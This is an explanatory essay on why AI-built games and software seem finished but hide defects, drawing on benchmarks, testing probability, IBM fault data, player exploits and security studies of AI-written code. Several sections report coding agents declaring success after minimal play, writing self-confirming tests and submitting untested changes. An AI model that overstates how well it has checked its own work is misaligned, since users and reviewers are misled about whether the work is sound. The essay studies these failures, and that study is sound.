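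Dong et al. provide better evidence about current models, because their evaluator played the games. They gave agents 50 design documents, ten for each of five game engines, and scored separate aspects of the results. For integration, the category closest to "it builds and loads", GPT-6 Astra earned 9.4 of 10 points on Godot and all 10 on Roblox Studio. For mechanics, it earned 8.2 of 20 points on Godot and 18.0 on Roblox Studio.

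The two engines had different games, so this isn't a fair comparison between them. But mechanics can clearly be either weak or strong when integration is nearly perfect. Across all models and engines, the games reached their ending in only 16% of runs.

Stricter automatic checks may still help. When Dong and colleagues moved a game from one engine to another, the game usually scored higher on Unity and Unreal Engine, which check more of a project before it runs.

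### Requirements the prompt leaves out

A short prompt forces the model to guess, and *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect fairly directly. It includes 50 web applications, each with a detailed list of requirements and a deliberately vague request. One vague request is for a shopping website with features such as a product list, a cart and a user system. Its detailed requirements also cover what happens when a product is out of stock.

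Six models built the applications from both the vague and the detailed requests. Their scores were the share of required tasks that worked, with harder tasks counting for more. On the first attempt, the models scored 9 to 18 percentage points lower with the vague requests. GPT-5.4 scored 49.7% with the vague requests and 68.1% with the detailed ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 55.7% and 68.1%.

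This is good evidence that missing information causes some of the failures, but it also shows that most have other causes. GPT-5.4 missed 50.3 points with the vague requests and 31.9 when it had every requirement in writing, so the added detail removed a little over a third of its shortfall. For Sonnet 4.6, it removed 28%.

Even these shares may overstate real defects. Wang and colleagues judged both versions against the detailed requirements, so an application built from a vague request could lose points for a sensible choice that differed from theirs. On the other hand, the vague requests still mentioned every function, and many real prompts leave some out.

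### Rules that involve several parts

A person or a model can check a button's position by looking at one part of the screen, but a rule usually involves several parts of the program. In the restart example, `update` is correct, and `startGame` is correct as long as it runs once. The defect comes from how they work together. Mini-Loot's upgrades failed for a similar reason, since two parts of the program expected different data.

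Larger programs have many more such connections. The original games in *SWE-Game* have a median of 3,367 lines of code and 32 scenes. One *Asuka-Bench* application ranks suppliers by an overall score based on each supplier's separate scores, and a chart has to agree with the same data. According to Wang and colleagues, most single-pass models fail at connections like these, which the requirements never spell out.

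*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 61 ordinary software tasks in which a user kept adding requirements to the same program. When an agent repaired one requirement, another was still unmet 20.9% of the time. New work also broke old work. Of the requirements that had already worked and were checked again later, 11.4% failed.

These results suggest that the parts of a program often interfere with each other. They don't prove that spreading a rule across many files causes defects, because none of these studies had agents write the same rule both in one file and in several. The restart bug fits into about twenty lines of a single file, so the number of places that use the same state may matter more than the number of files. In *SWE-Game*, poor connections between parts were also a much smaller problem for GPT-5.6 Luna than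 missing requirements.

### No ready-made test oracle

Standard coding benchmarks usually come with tests, but a new game has none. In *Game-Creation-Agents*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) regard this as the hard part of building games automatically. Their system, developed at Tencent, has to produce its own tests before it can judge its work. They warn that an agent's report that a scene works "is not evidence that it works".

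In this system, one agent turns the design into tests before another agent writes the code. This avoids the danger of a model writing a wrong rule and then a test that expects the wrong result. A finished game has to pass 39 checks before the system releases it.

Testing a game doesn't settle what counts as working correctly. When an AI system built a Gold Miner game, its own checks blocked the release because of a timing problem, failed calls to an image-comparison service and some unresolved metadata. Separate tests, which operated the game through its screen, confirmed that a player could retrieve minerals, earn the right amount of money, buy from the shop and reach the next level. They only partly confirmed that the hook's collisions, the final victory and the restart worked. The two sets of checks looked for different things, so each missed problems that the other found.

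A new game has no ready-made oracle, but it's hard to know how many defects this causes. One way to find out is to give the agent the rules in writing. Dong and colleagues gave agents design documents whose rules an evaluator could check one at a time, and the agents still usually earned less than half of the gameplay points. In *SWE-Game*, a full design document raised Opus 5's mechanics score only slightly. An agent that has the rules still needs to run the game and check its behaviour against them.

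### Tests that stop after one success

Agents do run their programs, but often not for long enough. Berube watched Gemini 3.1 Pro open its game in a browser, click around, complete one battle and declare success. The game was supposed to have 24 battles, and the upgrade screen first appears after the second, so the agent stopped one battle before it could have seen the broken upgrade options.

Feng and colleagues found a similar weakness in ordinary software. The 12 models they tested often left gaps when checking the program from the user's side.

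A passing test is also weak evidence when the agent wrote the test itself. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents develop features in stages and ran hidden tests on each stage. Agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 45.2% of the stages that finished with the agent's own tests failing. Among stages that followed a failed stage and finished with the agent's own tests passing, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests.

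*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 programs for engineering simulations that agents had tested and submitted, but that then failed an independent evaluation. Many agents had tried only a few cases, with checks too general to confirm the numbers. In 28.5% of the failures, the program and the agent's check on it shared an untested assumption or an error, so the check passed even though both were wrong. In another 6.0%, the agent changed the program after testing it and submitted the new version unchecked. The sample included only failed programs, so these figures don't measure how often agents test badly overall.

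More tests of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked agents to write programs that check other people's code, and some of these checkers rejected correct solutions because of an unjustified rule. The agents had tested them only on solutions that the rule allowed. *VerifierBench* calls this "confirmatory self-testing". In the platform game, it would mean winning the level ten times, each time from a freshly loaded page. All ten runs would succeed, and none would start a second loop.

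Lack of time doesn't seem to explain why agents stop. Dong and colleagues allowed an hour per game, and nine runs in ten finished before the limit. The games were also possible to build, since engineers working with coding agents made versions that averaged 96.4 out of 100. But those engineers spent 6 to 14 hours on each game, so it isn't clear that an agent could have done as well in one hour.

These findings show that agents' tests miss defects. Showing that better testing would lead to better games requires changing the testing, which Dong and colleagues did by giving agents instructions for systematic playtesting and repair. Scores rose. The instructions covered both playtesting and repair, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of testing, but it supports the idea that agents were stopping too soon.

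Poor tests don't always mean poor code, however. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) studied a strong agent working from precise specifications. Its finished programs passed every hidden test, including those for behaviour its own tests didn't cover. For instance, it correctly tied certain data to the user who owned it but never tested this. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the data to the browsing session instead, all the agent's tests still passed. An agent like this can deliver good programs for a long time and then get no warning from its tests when one is bad.

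### What training might reward

Developers often train models by scoring their output and reinforcing whatever scores well. A compile or a screenshot takes seconds to check, but playing a game takes much longer. The judge in *WebGameBench* took about 31 to 35 steps per game on average. If quick checks dominate training, models would learn to produce programs that build and look right, with less pressure to get the fifth level or the restart button right.

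This is plausible, but none of the studies here tests it. The closest evidence comes from *Asuka-Bench*. After three rounds of revision, every model did best at including the required elements, worse at making them work, and worst at handling unusual or invalid input. GPT-5.4, in one of its two set-ups, scored 98.0%, 90.1% and 86.0% respectively.

Part of that order is logical, since a button has to exist before it can work. Human programmers also find unusual input harder to handle, so the pattern doesn't have to be explained by the model's training.

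Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to handle unusual input comes from its training rather than from the agent program around it. They base this on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model that handled unusual input almost as well as ordinary use, but they tested it in just one agent program. Another model, Seed-2.0-Pro, had a gap of 12.8 points between ordinary and unusual use in one agent program and 6.9 points in another, so the agent program may matter too.

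A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with rewards for code that builds and looks right and the other with rewards for games that work when played. The second kind of reward is already feasible. You et al. describe their judge's three labels as a reward, although they used the labels only to evaluate models.

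## Why do some defects appear only after long testing?

Some defects appear only after a combination of events that most play sessions don't include. The restart defect is a mild case, since a player only has to restart in the middle of a game. Other defects appear only when several things happen in the right order or within a fraction of a second. If that is unlikely in any one session, a tester who plays only a few sessions usually won't see the defect, however closely they watch.

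### The chance of missing a defect

Suppose a session has a probability *p* of triggering a certain defect, so it misses the defect with probability 1 − *p*. If sessions are independent, meaning that what happens in one doesn't change the odds in the next, these probabilities multiply. The chance that *n* sessions all miss the defect is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a defect appears in one session in 50. The chance of missing it in all *n* sessions is 0.98^*n*, which has to fall to 0.05 or lower for a 95% chance of seeing the defect. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.98 gives 148.3, so it takes 149 sessions. At ten minutes a session, that is about 25 hours of play.

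| Chance per session | Chance that five sessions all miss it | Sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it | Times 10,000 players meet it, playing once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 14 | 2,000 |
| 2% | 90% | 149 | 200 |
| 0.2% | 99% | 1,497 | 20 |

Players can send in hundreds of bug reports about a game that its author never saw fail, because together they play far more sessions. If a defect appears in 2% of sessions, the author will probably miss it in five sessions, but 10,000 players who each play one session will encounter it about 200 times.

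A game can also contain many defects and still show none of them in a single session. If 20 defects each independently have a 2% chance of appearing in a session, an author who plays once has a 0.98^20, or about 67%, chance of seeing none of them. It takes 296 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding all 20.

Five clean sessions are weak evidence that a game works. If 45% of sessions hit a defect, five in a row would still be clean about 5% of the time (0.55^5), so at the usual 95% confidence level they show only that the failure rate is below about 45%. *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, 2005) gives a similar rule of thumb, that a program that has run for some number of hours without failing has only about a 50:50 chance of running that long again. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, the chance that the next five sessions are also clean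 is 6 in 11, or 55%.

A short bug list can mean that nobody tested much. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, discuss a large commercial system in which almost all the faults testers found before release were in parts that then gave almost no trouble in use. One explanation is that testers had checked those parts thoroughly and neglected the others. Fenton and Neil had no data on testing effort, so they couldn't confirm this explanation.

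### Sessions that repeat each other

The formula applies only when sessions are independent, and one person's sessions often aren't. Suppose players can take 50 equally popular routes through a game, and the defect lies on one of them. If 149 strangers each pick a route at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one finds the defect. If the author picks one route at random and plays it 149 times, the chance is still 2%. A QA tester who keeps a list and never repeats a route needs only 48 sessions to pass 95%.

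Automated game testers can keep reaching the easiest ending and rarely see the harder ones. *Automated Smoke Testing for Multi-ending Game Quests via Large Language Models* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested quests that each had several endings of increasing difficulty. In Minecraft, an agent trained by trial and error reached the easiest ending in 89.9% of its successful runs and the hardest in 2.7%. At that rate, it would need about 110 successful runs for a 95% chance of reaching the hardest ending at least once, assuming the runs were independent.

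Cai and colleagues built a system in which a language model drafts several broad plans for a quest before playing it. In Minecraft, this spread the runs fairly evenly over the three endings. When they removed the planning step and tried five language models in a cooking game, every run still completed its quest but took the easiest ending. A tester who looked only at the 100% completion rate would not have known that two of the three endings were untested.

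Planning helped less in StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game where the hardest endings depend on quick reactions. The system reached the hardest ending in 6.4% of its successes, compared with 10.3% for one of the trained agents.

Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Towards LLM-Based Automatic Playtest*, compared testers over 150 rounds of a puzzle game in which players match three sweets. One tester pressed random points on the screen, spent most of its time missing the start button, and ran only 3% to 5% of the program's lines. A tester guided by a language model ran 79% of the lines and crashed the game five times, while one that followed tactics learned from a human player ran 75% and crashed it once. Crash counts this small could differ by chance. Still, two testers can run almost the same code and find different problems, because a line that works in one state may fail in another.

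### How states multiply

A flag is a stored yes-or-no value, such as whether a door is open. Each independent flag doubles the number of possible states, so *k* flags give 2^*k* combinations. Ten flags give 1,024, and twenty give just over a million. At one combination per second, a tester would need 12 days to test every combination of twenty flags and 34 years for thirty.

*GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a very small text adventure called CASTLE, in which the player searches eight rooms for three fragments of a key. At least six yes-or-no flags matter: whether the bedside drawer is open, the storage room is unlocked, the ladder is in place, the chest is open, the lamp is lit, and the iron door in the basement is open. Together with the eight rooms the player can be in, these flags give 512 combinations. The small key, the ladder, the lamp and the three fragments can each be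 in any room or in the player's bag, which multiplies the total by 9^6, to about 272 million. This is an upper limit, because the locks rule out many of these combinations.

Most defects appear in many states, so testers can find them without visiting every state. In CASTLE, for example, a dropped object doesn't appear in the room's description. This happens with any portable object in any room, so a tester can find the defect by dropping one object and looking at the room.

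A defect that needs many conditions at once will rarely appear. If each flag is on half the time, a defect that needs six flags in particular positions has a 1 in 64 chance of appearing at a given moment. With ten flags, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. Testers also can't safely assume that software will work because it worked under similar conditions. A bridge that carries ten tonnes will also carry nine, but software lacks this continuity, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. It fails on specific and often obscure combinations of events.

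Some defects also appear only when the player acts in a certain order, and ten actions can be done in more than 3.6 million orders. CASTLE should require all three fragments to make the key, but it accepts any two. A player who collects all three before combining them gets the correct result and never sees the mistake. The bedroom description also reveals the small key before the player has opened the drawer that hides it, and a player who opens the drawer first won't notice.

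The effects of other defects build up through repetition. If a game fails to release a little memory at each restart, it may run normally for the first forty rounds and then slow down.

Timing can make a defect rarer still. Suppose the platform game checks what the character is touching sixty times a second, and goes wrong only if the character touches a coin and the spikes at the same check. If a player touches both at random moments within the same second, the chance that they coincide is 1 in 60. Most sessions won't include such a second.

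### IBM's 5,000-year faults

Edward Adams of IBM measured how rare real faults can be in a study published in 1984. He used failure reports that customers had sent in between 1975 and 1980, according to Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*. The study covered nine of IBM's most widely used products and estimated how often each fault would cause a failure. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, give the averages:

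| Years of use per failure, for one fault | Share of faults | Share of the failures users see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

About a third of the faults caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. IBM could learn about them because it had so many customers. Together, 5,000 installations accumulate 5,000 years of use in one year. In all nine products, these rarest faults made up between 31.2% and 34.3% of the total.

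The two most frequent groups contained 1.4% of the faults but caused 53.7% of the failures. The two rarest contained 61.6% of the faults and caused 2.9% of the failures. Later accounts sometimes misstate these figures. Littlewood says that more than 60% of the faults were 5,000-year faults, which is true only if the 1,580-year group is included. Ladkin treats the rarest third of the faults as though they caused a third of the failures, but in the table they cause less than 1%.

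Cobb and Mills argue that tests should imitate real use, because such tests tend to find the faults users will meet. They calculate that fixing a fault found this way lengthens the time between failures 21 times as much as fixing one found by trying to cover every path through the program. Their calculation treats all failures as equally bad, but a fault that deletes a saved game deserves attention even if few players ever meet it.

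Testing also gets slower because frequent faults tend to show up first, and once developers have fixed them, the rarer ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini report that in a command and control system, the expected time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th failure and the 130th, but total testing time had to grow by a factor of almost 12.

IBM's figures describe products already in customers' hands, so they shouldn't be applied directly to a first pass. IBM's testers had presumably removed many of the frequent faults before release. An untested first pass probably has a larger share of them, so the first few hours of testing should find unusually many faults. The kinds of events that trigger faults can also change as people use a program for longer. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) reports this change in an operating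 system followed for two years after its release.

### How many bugs an AI tester finds

Jiang and colleagues used CASTLE and 29 other small web games to measure how well AI agents find bugs. A system of AI agents built the games, which cover six genres, and kept adding features until another agent had reported enough suspected bugs. Three professional QA engineers then checked the reports and confirmed 124 bugs, which they sorted into three levels of difficulty:

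- **Easy**: a tester can see the problem from a single observation.
- **Medium**: a tester has to carry out a short series of actions and check them against a rule.
- **Hard**: a tester has to connect events that are far apart in the game.

The agents under test played by sending commands to the game program, one at a time, and reading the resulting text and state. After each command, an agent compared the result with what it had expected and, if they differed, tried to reproduce the problem before reporting it. Each agent worked either as a player, with access only to the game, or in a QA mode, with the design documents and source code as well. A separate model matched the agent's reports to the list of 124 confirmed bugs. The score is recall, the share of those bugs that the agent found.

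The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with step-by-step reasoning, had these results:

| Maximum steps per game | As a player | With documents and code |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.94% (21 bugs) | 25.00% (31 bugs) |
| 100 | 23.39% (29 bugs) | 34.68% (43 bugs) |
| 200 | 29.03% (36 bugs) | 41.13% (51 bugs) |
| 500 | 35.48% (44 bugs) | 48.39% (60 bugs) |

Ten times as many steps only about doubled the number of bugs found. Acting as a player, the agent found 16.94% of the bugs after 50 steps and 35.48% after 500. If all bugs were equally likely to appear at every step, and the steps were independent, it would have found 84% after 500.

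Part of the shortfall arises because some bugs are harder to find than others. In further tests with Opus 4.6 in QA mode, the agent found most of the easy bugs within about 300 steps, but only about 30% of the medium ones within 500. It was still finding hard bugs when the tests ended, so it would probably have found more with more steps.

When Jiang and colleagues removed the agent's memory, it kept going back to states it had already tested, and its recall soon levelled off. The full version, which remembered what it had done both within and between sessions, did better than versions with only one kind of memory or none.

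Knowing the rules helped the agent more than playing for longer. With documents and code, it found 43 bugs in 100 steps, almost as many as the 44 it found in 500 steps as a player. This is probably because a player lacks a test oracle, a reference for how the game should behave. For example, a player who makes a key from two fragments may assume the game is meant to work that way, even though the design document specifies three.

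Even so, the best agent missed more than half of the bugs. Finding an unknown bug seems much harder for these models than fixing one already described. GPT-5.2 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing reported bugs, but its best recall here was 22.58%.

The difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how long a bug takes to find. In a separate trial on CASTLE, the agent found the bedroom and dropped-object bugs in its first session but didn't find the two-fragment key bug until its second. The benchmark labels the key bug as easy, and it is easy to recognise, but a tester first has to solve enough puzzles to get two fragments. The bedroom bug is labelled easy in the list of bugs but medium in the instructions for the QA engineers.

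A more serious weakness is that the list of 124 bugs came entirely from AI agents' reports, so it leaves out any bug that no agent reported. The recall figures are therefore probably too high, by an unknown amount. If the games contained another 124 bugs that no agent reported, the best recall would be 24% instead of 48%.

The engineers checked 378 reports and found that 254 were not valid bugs. Some of those 254 may have been duplicates of real bugs, because the engineers' instructions had a label for duplicates but the published totals don't separate them. Most of the reports were still of no use, and recall doesn't measure this. Jiang and colleagues argue that missing a bug is usually worse than checking a false report. That is reasonable for a studio with QA staff, but a person who has never read the code would have to check about three reports to find one real bug.

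The benchmark also covers few timing defects. Its designers told the game-building agents to avoid heavy physics and random outcomes, and the testing agent sends one command at a time, so a defect like the doubled speed after a restart would rarely appear.

### Newer testers

Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and newer models can play for much longer. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) describe Buddy, an agent developed at Riot Games. They tested it on an unpublished 3D role-playing game, so the model couldn't have learned the solution from the internet. Buddy's only instruction was to win. It explored the world, talked to characters and finished the main quest, playing for more than 45 minutes without help.

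The median run cost $0.69 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a fairly small model. At that price, the 149 sessions needed for a 2% defect would cost about $103. This estimate is optimistic because the runs skipped the fights, and repeated runs might follow much the same route. Maniar and Banatt can vary the route by giving Buddy different personalities, such as a player who attacks everyone or one who avoids combat. In two completed trials with different personalities, Buddy explored the world in different orders and finished different side quests.

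Buddy mostly uses high-level commands, such as telling the character to talk to someone, and the game handles the walking. It reads the game's state directly and only sometimes takes a screenshot, so it is better suited to finding a quest that can't be finished than a jump that feels wrong or a button hidden behind a picture.

After a successful run, a coding agent can turn Buddy's actions into a script that replays them on later versions of the game without using a language model. Checking thousands of quests after every change then takes little compute. But a script follows the same route every time, so running it 149 times on an unchanged game won't find a defect off that route.

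## How do players find ways to win without playing as intended?

An exploit lets a player skip the intended effort while every function runs as written. It is harder to notice than a crash because the game doesn't stop and no error appears. Players find exploits by doing things the author had no reason to try, such as walking back the way they came, repeating an action hundreds of times, or reading the data their browser sends to the game's server.

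### One coin taken three times

Suppose the platform game has three rooms in a row: a start room with an easy coin, a corridor with the door and no coins, and a spike room with the other two coins. The model handles rooms and coins like this:

```
function enterRoom(room) {
  coinsOnScreen = [...room.coins];
  putPlayerAtEntrance(room);
}

function takeCoin(coin) {
  coinsOnScreen = coinsOnScreen.filter(c => c !== coin);
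  score += 10;
  if (score >= 30) openDoor();
}
```

`enterRoom` copies the room's list of coins onto the screen. `takeCoin` removes a coin from the screen, adds 10 points, and opens the door once the score reaches 30. But nothing changes the room's list, so every coin comes back when the character returns to the room.

A player takes the easy coin three times, stepping into the corridor and back between pickups. The score reaches 30, the door opens, and the player walks through with all three lives, having never seen the spike room. Each extra coin now takes a few seconds to collect, whereas the player had to lose a life for it when coins came back only after a death.

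The missing rule is that a coin counts once per game, not once per visit to the room. To enforce it, the program needs a list of taken coins that persists after the player leaves the room. `takeCoin` adds to the list, `enterRoom` leaves out any coin on it, and `startGame` empties it. If the model omits the step that empties the list, the next game has no coins and nobody can win it.

The author's prompt specified a door that opens at 30 points, and the program has one. But the author wanted the player to collect all three coins, and a score of 30 guarantees that only if each coin gives points just once.

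Someone who plays as intended goes from the start room through the corridor to the spike room, collects the last two coins, and comes back to the door. They never see a coin return, however often they play this route, because the corridor is the only room they enter twice and it has no coins. Checking the prompt's requirements one at a time doesn't reveal the problem either, since the coin adds 10 points and the door stays shut at 20. The winning screen also looks the same as after an honest game. A tester who dies might see a coin come back, depending on where the character reappears, but some games do that on purpose, so the tester may not report it.

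### Five kinds of exploit

The platform game could have other exploits too, each with its own missing rule.

| Kind of exploit | In the platform game | Missing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Winning with no input | The character starts on a lift that carries it through all three coins to the door | The player has to act to win |
| One strategy that beats all others | Spikes hurt only a walking character, so constant jumping is always safe | Jumping carries some cost or risk |
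| Repeated rewards | The easy coin returns on every visit | Each coin pays once per game |
| Skipped obstacles | The character can climb off the top of the screen and walk above the spikes | The level has a solid ceiling |
| Values the browser reports | The browser sends the final score to a leaderboard, which stores any number | The server checks the score itself |

A dominant strategy may not break any rule, so whether it is a defect depends on what the author wanted. The other four are easier to judge, but a tester still has to think to try them.

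### A control run with no input

Winning with no input is the easiest unintended win to test for, because the same test works for every game. *SWE-Game* (Chen et al.) paired each demonstration that an agent submitted with a second run of a fresh copy of the game, for the same length of time but with no input. An outcome earned credit only if it happened in the first run and not in the second.

If a demonstration wins after 40 seconds and an untouched copy of the game also wins within 40 seconds, the demonstration's win doesn't count. The two runs have to be equally long, because a ten-second run of the untouched copy would end before it won.

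This control catches a lift that completes the level by itself, a countdown that always ends in victory, and enemies that walk off a ledge and die. In their instructions for moving a game to the Unity engine, Chen and colleagues also ban hidden shortcuts to a win and any success triggered by elapsed time rather than by the player.

The control can't catch an exploit that needs even one key press. In the repeated-coin game, an idle character stays in the start room and doesn't win, so a demonstration that takes the same coin three times would pass the control. A game that anyone can win by holding down the right arrow would also pass. The control shows that the player's input mattered, but not that winning took any skill. It can also miss a slow automatic win. If a level registers a win after two minutes without any input, but the longest demonstration lasts one minute, every control run will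 end before the win occurs.

The rule also denies credit for some correct behaviour. A player who does nothing until the countdown ends should usually lose, but demonstrating that loss earns no credit because the untouched copy loses too.

Chen and colleagues' replays of input from the original game can show that the intended route works, but they don't test other routes. To find the repeated coin, a tester could try to win without entering the spike room. An agent or a person has to explore the game to do this, and someone must first decide that winning this way shouldn't be possible.

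### Released games that players broke

Leaderboards give players a reason to look for exploits. RAXXO Studios, in *How I Built an Anti-Cheat System for a CSS Game*, describes Center This Div, a joke game made with Claude Code in a few days. Players try to drag a box to the exact centre of the screen, and a leaderboard ranks them by how close they get. Within two hours of its release in April 2026, someone had submitted a perfect score. The server stored whatever distance the browser sent, so the cheater could send a number without playing.

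The developer added checks in three rounds:

- The first round limited how often anyone could submit and rejected scores that were exactly zero or implausibly small. A slightly less perfect invented score still got through.
- The second required a signed token, which showed that the page had loaded and let the server check how much time had passed. The browser also had to report how many times the pointer had moved, but a cheater could invent that number too. People got past this round as well.
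- The third looked for suspicious patterns, such as numbers that were too tidy or the same result submitted repeatedly.

After more than 3,000 attempts, the best score the developer considers legitimate was 0.020184 pixels from the centre. That record depends partly on the filters, which would also have rejected a legitimate score if it was small enough.

MetalBear, which makes developer tools, had a similar problem with its vibe-coded version of Minesweeper. *Nitzan from Daylight hacked our vibe-coded minesweeper* (Bukchin, 2026) explains that the leaderboard depended mostly on speed, but the server got all its times from the player's browser. Nitzan, of the security company Daylight, reported the flaw and supplied a test with three cases. The server had to reject an impossibly fast game, accept a fast human game, and reject a game that claimed a plausible time when almost no time had passed.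 The human game checked that the fix didn't punish good players.

MetalBear's server now measures the time itself. The browser still receives enough information to work out where every mine is, so a program could wait a believable number of seconds and then submit a perfect game. According to Bukchin, the company doesn't plan to fix that.

SpaceMolt is an online space game played by AI agents, and Claude wrote almost all of its code. A security audit four days after launch led its developers to fix 28 critical issues, including combat exploits, according to SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026). In April, a feature that worked as requested took the server down. SpaceMolt's *Welcome to AI Tech Debt* (2026) explains that players could send unlimited distress calls, which created rescue missions for others nearby. One player sent 2,300, each creating about 25 missions, and the server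 eventually ran out of memory.

The player may not have been trying to win anything, but the missing rule is much like the one for the coin, since a single distress call or coin is harmless. The developers added a one-hour wait between calls, blocked duplicate missions, and made the server regularly clear expired ones. They call this kind of failure the most common bug that AI introduces, but they report in the same post that the largest group among more than 300 recent fixes involved several processes using the same data at once. Abuse is clearly a recurring problem for them, but it may not be the biggest one.

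SpaceMolt's (2026) release notes from about July list smaller loopholes. Money that one player gave another had counted as earnings, so two players could in principle have raised their totals by passing the same money back and forth. Players had also received credit for evading a customs scan when they had nothing illegal on board.

SpaceMolt's *Dispatches from the Void* describes how one captain with one ship captured the flagship of every pirate boss, and then their backup ships. The developers responded by changing how pirates build, crew and fuel their fleets, so they evidently didn't want it to stay that easy, though the captain may simply have played extremely well.

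Some exploits are obvious to players. A child testing games for Vibe Arcade noticed that scores from easy mode ranked above scores from hard mode, so players who wanted a high rank had no reason to choose hard. The developers had to change how the site stored scores and give each mode its own ranking.

In *Behind the Scenes*, cahaseler (2026), a developer of SpaceMolt who has never opened its code, thinks real players find bugs better than any tests he could have asked Claude to write in advance. This is partly because there are so many players, but also because their goals differ from the developer's. These accounts can't show how common exploits are, though, since developers are more likely to write about a game that someone has broken.

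### Features that work for the wrong people

Users can exploit ordinary applications in much the same way. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders but never checks whether an order belongs to the person asking for it. The feature seems to work because every honest customer sees the right order, but a hostile user can read other people's orders.

Every's *I vibe coded a security risk* describes this kind of mistake in testing. The writer checked that an agent could connect to the application, but not whether someone without permission could. The same thing can happen to a product with many users. Engadget's *Moltbook, the AI social network, exposed human credentials* reports that a social network whose founder hadn't written any of its code exposed the credentials of thousands of people through a flaw found by the security company Wiz.

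In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI-written code works but isn't secure. They started with 150 real security flaws, removed the code around each one, and asked agents to rewrite it from a description. They made three tasks from each flaw, ranging in size from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of a project. The descriptions covered what the code had to do but not security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked, and a separate set ran the known attack against the running program.

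Each of the six agents attempted each of the 450 tasks once. Their code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but it both worked and resisted the attack in only 16.4% to 25.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked in 89.1% of tasks and both worked and resisted the attack in 24.7%, so about 72% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

In one task, Kimi K3 had to write code that imports uploaded files. It wrote its own tests, found and fixed a problem with damaged files, and finished with 33 checks. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it trusted the files' contents too much. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose a safer way to read the same files and passed both sets.

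Agents did best at memory safety, which includes checks that a program doesn't read or write outside the memory it has reserved. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts at those tasks both worked and were secure. The figure was 18.3% for access control, which covers who may do what, and 0.7%, or one attempt in 144, for tasks about withholding private information.

Wu and colleagues explain this by the kind of rule involved. A careful programmer routinely checks the size of a piece of data, but can't tell from the code alone who should be allowed to see it. The descriptions didn't include that rule either, so some of these failures reflect missing information as well as carelessness. The coin's missing rule was also absent from the prompt.

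Asking for secure code helped when Wu and colleagues repeated the test on four models, adding one sentence that requested secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share that worked, secure or not, fell by only 1.5 points. Two other models gained about 16 and 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1. The models still did very badly at withholding private information, perhaps because a general reminder doesn't tell them which information is private.

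Older benchmarks found the same gap. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced *SusVibes*, a benchmark in which agents build features that human developers had once written insecurely and later repaired. In slides about the benchmark, Songwen Zhao reports that the agent with the most working solutions produced working code for 57% of tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. The best agent on *SecureVibeBench* (2026), which covers 105 C and C++ tasks, wrote code that was both correct and secure for 23.8% of them.

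Newer models do better. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that, on tasks from *SusVibes*, 87.2% of Claude Fable 5.1's solutions worked and 37.4% were both working and secure, compared with 60.3% and 19.6% for Fable 5.0. These figures don't count solutions that a model had apparently memorised from its training data as successes. Counting them raises Fable 5.1's secure rate to 41.3%. The agents were also told to follow good security practice, which made this test easier in that respect than the one without a reminder. Compagna's company, Endor Labs, sells security products and has an interest in the problem, but its results fit the pattern in the academic studies.

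These rates don't apply to AI-written code in general, because the researchers chose tasks where a human developer had already made a security mistake. The original human code in Wu and colleagues' benchmark would, by design, score 100% for function and zero for security, so the benchmark can't show that AI makes these mistakes more often than people do. The rates of secure code may also be too high, since code that resists one known attack may be open to another.

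Human programmers can miss such flaws for years. Takahashi (2026), in *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*, reports that Fiedler, a specialist in game networking, had Claude Fable 5 review his ten-year-old libraries, which many games use. Fiedler had thought they were completely secure, but the review found security bugs that he had to fix.

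## Why do authors and reviewers think the first pass is finished?

People often judge a first pass by its looks, a few minutes of play, or the model's report, none of which is a good guide to whether the rules work. Studies of AI-built games and programs show this fairly directly for outside reviewers and model judges. The evidence about authors is weaker because most of it comes from research on cash machines, an online shop and programmers' speed.

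### What polish used to show

Until recently, a game with animated menus, music and consistent artwork usually took weeks to make, and its developer would have restarted it hundreds of times in those weeks. Someone making the platform game that way would almost certainly have restarted in mid-jump at some point and noticed the character running at double speed. Polish was therefore indirect evidence of testing. A coding agent can now add the menus and music before anyone has tried restarting the game.

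Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens the evidence. Let *w* be the share of games that work, *a* the share of working games that look polished, and *b* the share of broken games that look polished. The chance that a polished game works is:

*aw* / (*aw* + *b*(1 − *w*))

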